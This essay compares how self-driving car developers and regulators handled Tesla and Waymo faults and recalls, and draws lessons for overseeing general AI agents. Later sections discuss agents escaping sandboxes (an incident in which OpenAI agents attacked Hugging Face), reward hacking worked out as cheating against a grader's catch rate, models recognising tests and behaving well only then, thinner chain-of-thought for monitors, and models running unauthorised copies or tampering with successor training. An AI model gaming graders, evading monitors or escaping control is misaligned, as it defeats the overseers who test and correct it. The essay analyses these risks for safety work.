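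When Waymo compares a candidate release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases, it tries to link improvements to particular engineering changes. It also compiles a "hillclimbing report", a set of frequently measured indicators that show whether a change had the expected effect. These comparisons cannot reveal a regression in a situation that the tests leave out.

### Four cases and where they went wrong

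| Case | Vehicles | Where it went wrong | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops, 2022 | 53,822 | An intended trade-off that the regulator rejected | Tesla removed the function, but recalled the software again in 2023, partly over incomplete stops |
| Traffic violations under Tesla's Full Self-Driving, 2025 | 2,882,566 | Not known | No published finding |
| Waymo passing stopped school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | A wrong prediction combined with a wrong priority; later incidents not known | NHTSA is checking whether the fix worked |
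| Waymo entering freeway construction zones, 2026 | 3,871, then 4,488 | Perception, a wrong priority or both | Waymo has stopped freeway driving |

None of these cases can be confidently attributed to a training signal that failed to capture a rule, because the public files describe what the cars did and sometimes which function failed, but not the rewards or training data. The evidence for this cause is strongest in the school bus case.

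### Tesla's rolling stops

From October 2020, a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised Level 2 system, could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's recall report of January 2022, the system did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction and every road there had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Owners could choose a driving profile called "Assertive" that included rolling stops.

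Tesla had designed the car to roll through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. The company knew of no crashes caused by the function, but the law requires a full stop. After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to disable the function with a software update.

Disabling the rolling-stop function was easy because engineers had written it and its speed threshold. Tesla has since moved city driving to an end-to-end network. If such a network learns rolling stops from human drivers, engineers have no function to delete and must change the training data or add a rule outside the network. Even the earlier software was hard to correct completely. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles over several FSD faults, including entering junctions with stop signs without stopping completely.

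### Red lights, wrong lanes and the missing profile

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. Most reports involved driving into a junction against a red light or moving into an oncoming lane. Six crashes happened after a car entered a junction on red, and in at least some of them the car had apparently stopped completely first.

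Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests the fault was repeatable and therefore easier to study. Tesla has since taken action there, but fixing one junction doesn't show that the planner behaves differently at others.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports from companies and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include what the system perceived, whether that perception was correct and what the system planned to do.

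These are the right questions for separating perception failures from planning failures. If the log shows a green light when the light was red, perception failed, but if it shows a red light and a plan to go, the planner seems to be at fault. In an end-to-end network, though, the recorded colour may be an auxiliary output that the planner does not use. Tesla would need to rerun the scene with only the light changed to learn whether the light affects the planned path.

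Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand when it requested more time, and NHTSA extended the deadline for some of the answers to 23 February. In March, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of Tesla, on driving in poor visibility. According to Electrek, it covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA is examining whether FSD can detect and respond to reduced visibility, so perception is the main suspected cause in that investigation. NHTSA has not published a cause for the traffic violations.

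Driver-selectable styles make the question harder. In October 2025, Tesla released a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other profiles, and NHTSA said it had contacted the company about it. The document that opened the traffic-violation investigation doesn't mention profiles. The December letter asks for 33 details about each report, including the map version, but not which profile the driver had selected. Tesla may well have this information in its logs, but without it, outsiders can't tell whether the violations are concentrated in the faster profiles.

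Each driving profile changes the intended trade-off, so a developer needs separate evidence for each profile. Suppose a fifth of drivers choose a fast profile with a collision risk of 1 in 5,000 per left turn, and everyone else uses one with a risk of 1 in 50,000. The average risk is about 1 in 18,000, which doesn't show that the fast profile causes 71% of the collisions. Oncoming drivers are also exposed to the risk, although they can't choose the profile.

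Some regulators object to the trade-offs a system is designed to make. Sweden urged the European Union to reject FSD because of its custom speed offset, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in June. The offset lets the driver decide how far the car's speed may depart from the posted limit, so any resulting speeding is an intended trade-off.

In a robotaxi, the company makes that choice. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, describes a petition that NHTSA received on 23 September. The regulator counts four incidents and no crashes, estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles, and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. The cars may have sped because they misread the signs, lacked data on the school's hours, or learned to speed from human drivers. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over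 Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to a report that a Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised system often misread speed limits. That finding makes misread signs a plausible cause, although it concerns a different version of the system.

### School buses and a documented regression

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 is the clearest public example of one change disturbing another behaviour. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

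The fault in the car's behaviour arose when the unchanged features received different predictions, so a regression test limited to those features might have passed.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this through its monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October, began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Police issued 12 citations in the meantime, but no car hit anyone.

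Under the fix, staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The fault therefore required both a wrong prediction and a ranking that let the prediction override the law. Waymo doesn't explain whether engineers wrote that ranking, and so stated the intended behaviour badly, or a model learned it from a training signal that missed a rule.

On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to conduct a recall. The report doesn't give the human rate, but the decision suggests that matching ordinary drivers would not have been enough. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

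The problem continued after the recall. NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query into the fix, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix.

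The period after the fix lasted almost a year, compared with about two months between the faulty release's broad deployment and the end of the fix. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix and the other 40% fell within those two months, the number per day would still have dropped by about 73%. Adjusting for fleet growth would make the improvement larger, and adjusting for school holidays would make it smaller. Waymo's cars still passed stopped buses after the recall, but the incidents don't show whether the original fault survived, a later release brought it back, or the cars had a second fault all along.

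### Construction zones on freeways

| Dates in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six incidents | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions and a recall; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
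| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents involving closed lanes | California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways everywhere |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first two rows. In it, Waymo says the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The Phoenix cars failed to recognise the closures, so those incidents look like perception failures. The "and/or" leaves the cause of the Bay Area incidents open. Waymo could test for each cause by rerunning each drive with the closure correctly marked. If a car still entered the zone, it would have a priority fault.

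The June update addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also added information about planned closures and increased remote help. These changes were sensible, but making them together makes it harder to learn which fault was responsible.

The third group of incidents came after that update. In one, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state imposed its ban on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101.

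KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that Waymo's ban from California freeways will last until the company corrects the problems. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. Waymo's own pause also covers Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The company then recalled 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

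We can't tell from the counts alone whether the June update helped. The first two rows total 13 incidents and the third has 11. If the cars encountered 1,000 closures in the spring and 4,000 in the autumn, the failure rate fell by 79%, from 1.3% to 0.28%. If they encountered the same number in both seasons, it fell by only 15%. Waymo should know the approximate number of closures, but the published accounts don't include it.

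Seven cars making the same kind of mistake in one day also shows that, unlike human drivers, who misread a row of cones individually, cars running the same planner can all fail at the same place. A statistical test therefore can't treat these incidents as independent. However, a developer that spots the first car entering a closure can warn the rest within minutes.

Removing freeways from the ODD works immediately and avoids the risk of side effects from retraining. But it leaves the fault in the planner and moves passengers to slower streets with more junctions and pedestrians.

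### Faults in the response to a hazard

A May 2026 recall over flooded roads gives better evidence that the problem went beyond detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Stopping suddenly on a fast road is also dangerous, so this may have been a poorly chosen trade-off. It may also have been a gap in training, and the defect description doesn't show which.

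On the same day as the latest freeway recall, Waymo recalled the same 4,488 vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company is still working on a remedy. Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that a vision-language model helps the Driver understand. It also acknowledged that such models are too slow for real-time control. The car might have misread the signal, received the interpretation too late or given it too little weight, and each fault would need a different correction.

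### When a fleet becomes more assertive

Waymo has also deliberately changed how its cars drive. In late 2025, it told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had been making them "confidently assertive" because cars that always gave way held up other people and could not serve San Francisco's busy streets at scale. Passengers and other drivers noticed quicker lane changes and less hesitation.

This can be a good change, since needless stops cause delay and sometimes crashes. But Waymo doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after comparison of waiting times, accepted gaps or collisions. Its public crash totals combine many releases, so they don't show the effect of this one change.

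Waymo's recall report attributes the school bus fault to the change in prediction and doesn't mention a policy of assertive driving, although the fault appeared in the same months and also involved a car moving to avoid being in the way.

Crash counts would be a slow way to find out whether more assertive driving causes more injury crashes. If it raised Waymo's injury-crash rate by 20% from the earlier figure of 0.67 per million miles, the company would need about 245 million miles on the new setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% false-alarm rate. That is nearly as many miles as it had driven in total by June 2026. Waymo could detect changes in the gaps its cars accept, and in how often oncoming drivers have to brake for them, within days.

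## What driving practice suggests for other goal-directed AI

A general AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by writing code, browsing the web or operating software. Its developers have much the same problem as the developers of a driving planner, because both systems learn in training how to balance finishing the job against avoiding harm, and nobody writes that balance down. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a database, and the agent finds a large old table that looks unused. It can delete the table now, or wait an hour for somebody to confirm that nothing depends on it. As with the left turn, going ahead saves time but carries a small risk of serious damage.

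Seven practices from driving might help. Each relies on conditions that cars mostly meet and agents often don't.

| Practice | What it relies on in driving | Do general agents meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating domain | Roads, speeds and weather that people can list and a car can recognise | Partly, if the developer limits their tools and network access |
| Human benchmark | Millions of people doing the same task, with crash records | Only for common tasks with good records |
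| Reward audit | A short reward, and a simulator that knows whether the car crashed | Rarely, because graders can miss harm and cheating |
| Independent runtime check | Physical limits, direct sensor data and a fairly safe way to stop | For some actions, such as deleting files |
| Staged exposure | Harm that grows with the miles driven | For everyday errors, but not for rare severe ones |
| Incident reporting | Agreed definitions of harm, and frequent minor events | Minor events are frequent, but few definitions are agreed |
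| Safety case | A stated use, known hazards and, in many countries, an authority that can refuse approval | The first two in part, the third hardly at all |

### A limited domain and a human to compare with

An operating domain is useful because the company can change its boundary. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, the company took them off freeways. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the set of tools, accounts and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. The research stage relies on sandboxes, which are computing environments with restricted access to other systems. A sandbox is a better boundary than a phrase like "software engineering tasks" because an engineer can check which connections are open.

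The boundary also has to hold against the system inside it. A car can't build a road out of Phoenix, but an agent that writes software may find a way around a restriction. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and NPR credits the incident with drawing public attention to catastrophic risk (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By mid-October, new cases of agents acting outside their instructions had been coming to light every week or two, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

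Even a secure sandbox doesn't settle the trade-off. If it contains the database, the agent can still delete the table.

The human benchmark would work quite well for the database. An assessor could give the agent and some experienced administrators the same 500 requests, after hiding an in-use table in some of them, and then compare wrongful deletions and hours spent waiting. This is another form of the gap test. It needs a task that competent people do often and somebody who knows the right answer.

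Much work on advanced AI concerns harms for which no such comparison exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an influential definition of catastrophic harm as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Ordinary office workers almost never cause harm on that scale, so years of matching their record would provide very little evidence about an agent's risk of causing it.

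Average rates also don't show the effect of copying one model everywhere. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ an administrator with a 1% chance per year of deleting a vital table. About ten companies would lose a table each year. If they all use the same agent instead, and it has a 1% chance per year of a fault that affects every customer, the average is still ten companies a year, but when the fault occurs, all 1,000 lose a table. The seven Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes on one day were a small example of this problem.

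### What the grader pays for

Knox and colleagues could convert driving rewards into kilometres per crash because those rewards had few terms and the simulator knew when the car had crashed. An auditor can attempt the same sum for an agent. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests, nothing when it fails, and −1 if the grader catches it cheating, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests. If it can solve a share $h$ of the tasks honestly, and the grader catches a share $d$ of cheats, cheating has the higher expected reward when

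$$1 - 2d > h$$

When $h$ is 60%, the grader has to catch at least 20% of cheats to make honesty the better strategy. On harder tasks, where $h$ is 20%, it has to catch at least 40%. These figures are invented. In practice, $d$, the share of cheats caught, is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the cheats a grader missed. The auditor has to estimate it from the ones that people found.

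OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examine its training. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists the questions, including whether the training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Some planners trained on the NAVSIM score drifted in a similar way.

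### Checks on single actions

Some runtime checks transfer easily from driving to other agents. A rule that blocks every deletion without a fresh backup works whatever the agent's reasons are, much as a stopping-distance rule works for any planner. Stopping is also often safer for a software agent than for a car on a motorway. Pausing before deleting a table usually causes only a delay, though stopping halfway through moving data can do more harm.

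Actions whose harm depends on meaning, such as sending a misleading email, are hard to check because there is no physical measure for them like stopping distance. The checker may have to be another language model, which could miss the same problems as the first, just as Waymo's Critic could miss the same problems as the Driver.

Reading a model's reasoning is another source of evidence. OpenAI says it monitors full records of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. But Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, according to the online publication Transformer. A monitor that relies on this text therefore has less evidence. People assessing a driving planner have a similar difficulty with stated reasons, but they can at least measure where the car went.

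### Staged exposure and small warnings

A small trial can limit the harm from an agent's common errors, much as a mileage cap does for a new driving release. If the agent wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 30,000 tasks has a 95% chance of revealing at least one case.

This approach fails when the earliest stage carries some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

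Miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure for cars, but the number of users is a poor one for agents, since ten copies with access to a company's training code could do more damage than ten million copies that suggest recipes. OpenAI's requirement that Astra pass an alignment evaluation before internal use therefore comes at a sensible point. The equivalent in driving would be checking a planner before it enters the test track. A check that early makes little sense for a car, but it makes good sense for a system that can affect the outside world from inside the laboratory.

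Driving also produces a steady supply of minor events. Waymo learned about its school bus fault before any of its cars hit a child, partly because passing a stopped school bus is illegal even when no one is hurt. Regulators and developers can record each violation without first agreeing on how strongly it predicts serious harm.

Agents also produce minor events, but it is less clear which ones count. Feakins and colleagues raise this problem for goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards the wrong objective. They ask whether misspecification becomes a hazard only when it causes billions of dollars in damage, or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming, and who decides. In ordinary safety engineering, a hazard is any potential source of harm, so the wrongful deletion would go into the hazard log even if the company had a backup.

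OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the sources for its risk assessments. A threshold of "serious" makes sense for legal duties, but it would have excluded most of what made driving data informative. A better log for agents would include every unauthorised deletion, every attempt to get around a restriction and every false report of success. It would also record how many tasks the agents attempted with access to live systems, because incident counts are hard to interpret without that number, just as crash counts are without miles driven.

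More reporting won't help much if minor events don't predict serious ones. A planner that takes short gaps produces near misses as well as crashes, but an agent that breaks rules only when it detects no monitoring could have an excellent log until it causes serious harm.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The first widely cited proposals for safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, came in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, March 2024) describes sixteen arguments a developer might use and rates each on whether a developer could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. Monitoring, externalised reasoning and testbeds came out best, but no argument received the top rating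 on all three scales. The externalised reasoning argument requires a model to think in readable text, so it looks weaker given Astra's terser reasoning.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., October 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It also admitted that nobody had a clear idea what such a safety case would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on the question the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

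How long a safety case lasts depends heavily on the kind of claim it makes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety directly, claims that hold only under stated constraints, and claims based on a system's capabilities. A driving case mostly relies on constraints, claiming that the car is acceptably safe on certain roads and in certain weather. Researchers at the AI Security Institute instead drafted an "inability" argument, which claims that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. No one makes this argument for cars, since any car can hurt someone. An inability argument is stronger while it holds, because it covers every use, but the next model may be capable enough to make it false.

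In 2025 Habli and colleagues proposed the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It places the AI inside a wider system and a particular setting, and covers both narrow and general-purpose systems. This approach suits a robotaxi, whose safety also depends on remote operators and maintenance. It is harder to apply to an agent whose setting keeps changing, such as one that a customer may use for bookkeeping one day and network administration the next.

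#### What safety engineers say is missing

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In critical industries, work on a safety case starts during design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly explain why a finished model is safe to deploy. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test flights ended without a crash.

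The contrast with frontier AI is fair for jet engines, but less so for learned planners. Like a frontier AI developer, the developer of an end-to-end planner can't point to the design decision that made it wait 6 seconds for a gap. Driving is therefore a closer but less reassuring precedent for frontier AI than aerospace. Both kinds of developer can still document why they chose the rewards and data, and what they did when a check failed.

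Feakins and colleagues found that one published AI template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. A driving case would have the same fault if it cited a test report for the claim "left turns are safe" without explaining why those tests were enough.

Their own example is an argument that a frontier system won't have a catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events: a model behaving well only to deceive its developers, and a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, it describes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The example is a sketch built from published research and does not assess a real model.

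They also identify a difficulty with the usual definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. If an outcome such as human extinction has infinite severity, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and no safeguard could be enough. British safety law requires only that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an owner can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they gained. That rule may work for a company, but people would then dispute who may accept a risk on everybody else's behalf. Car regulators have an easier job because people broadly agree on what a crash is and society already tolerates some crashes.

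#### Later cases and an outside review

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) answers some of this criticism. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. They would then make the safety argument during development, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines are a first step towards them.

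Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does part of the same job in its risk reports, where it argues from evidence to a conclusion about risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but identified some places where more analysis would help. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

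This disagreement is useful because a reviewer of a risk report can judge the risk to be low and still say that the developer may have passed its own limit. An authority would make the same kind of check by measuring whether a planner keeps to its stated 6-second gap.

### When a system can recognise a test

All of this evidence is weaker if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in odd scenarios. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

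Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra expressed much more test awareness than its predecessor. The true rate may be even higher because the model also puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo tested the model and concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a similar warning that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test awareness.

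A little algebra shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of real tasks. It recognises a share $q$ of tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real work for a test. Testers then see misbehaviour in only $(1-q)p$ of their runs. By the rule of three, $n$ clean tests give a 95% upper limit of

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

If the model recognises none of 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit rises to 1 in 100, and if it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. Testers don't know $q$, because a model may recognise a test without putting that into words.

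None of the planner tests described earlier was designed to find anything similar in a car. The closest are Waymo's comparisons of simulated and track runs and Waabi's paired tests, which should detect some differences between test and road behaviour, whatever their cause. A planner could behave differently in tests without recognising that it was being tested. If it learned by imitation from real footage and by reinforcement learning in rendered scenes, each kind of image came with a different training signal. It could then, in principle, accept 4.6-second gaps on real streets but wait for 6-second gaps in the simulator simply because the images differ.

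In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen diesels contained software that detected an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for it in the code. If a neural network learned to do the same thing, the behavior would be spread through its weights, and investigators could not look for it that way.

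A driving developer can check for the problem by finding real turns in the fleet's records, rebuilding them in simulation and comparing the gaps the planner takes in simulation with those it took on the road. Developers of agents can do something similar with records of real tasks, provided the agent can't tell from the replay that it is being tested. This is easier in driving because the fleet makes thousands of ordinary left turns that nobody set up as tests. An agent's opportunities to do harm are rarer and more varied, so testers usually have to invent them, and invented situations are more likely to look odd.

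### Assessors inside the company

A vehicle authority has legal power but may never see the training signal. The new outside evaluators at AI companies can see much of the training signal for those companies' systems, but only because the companies invited them.

| | Vehicle authority under the UN Regulation | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
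| What it sees | Safety case, audits and tests; rewards are not on the published list | Internal tools, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models, selected evaluations, training transcripts and safety case documents |
| Duration | As long as the approval lasts | Ongoing | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |
| Main power | Refusing approval | Publishing its findings | Publishing its findings, with limits |

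Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's "employee-like" access in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, according to Сизов, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

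These terms are a clear improvement on the older agreement under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That agreement let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers had to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a harsher one.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to intermediate versions of the model. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. This is better access for checking an objective than any vehicle authority is known to have asked for.

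The limits on Transluce's access are considerable, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where Apollo expects some of the worst risks. The full report does go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce may tell the public if restrictions affected its conclusions.

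Access to staff is another weak point. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". An assessor of the short-gap planner might learn more from one engineer who remembers adding a punctuality bonus than from extensive test reports. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it separately. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

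In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but finds that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Funding also complicates independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies supply access and computing credits. Anthropic and its partner Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Vehicle approval has a similar problem when manufacturers can choose among authorities, but a manufacturer can't end an authority's legal power to investigate.

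### Where the comparison may mislead

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank examiners. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of the complaint. The point about revocable authority still stands. METR can tell the public that a model is unsafe, but a vehicle authority can keep a car it judges unsafe off the road.

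According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads the method, because British military safety cases continue for as long as the equipment is in service. They are right about the rules, but the critics may well be right about how a company in a hurry would use safety cases. Regulators kept checking Waymo's school bus fix after the recall, but an AI agent developer with nobody to answer to could treat its case as finished much earlier.

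More fundamentally, OpenAI itself doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. A left turn will be much the same task next year, so a developer can repeat the gap test on every release and compare the results. But the agent that tidies a database this year may be running the whole company's systems next year, and the old 500 requests would then test only a small part of what it can do. Developers could limit this problem by tying each approval to a fixed list of tools and permissions, and by requiring a new safety case whenever the list grows. That would give the agent something like an operating domain, but would remove some of the generality that makes it worth buying.
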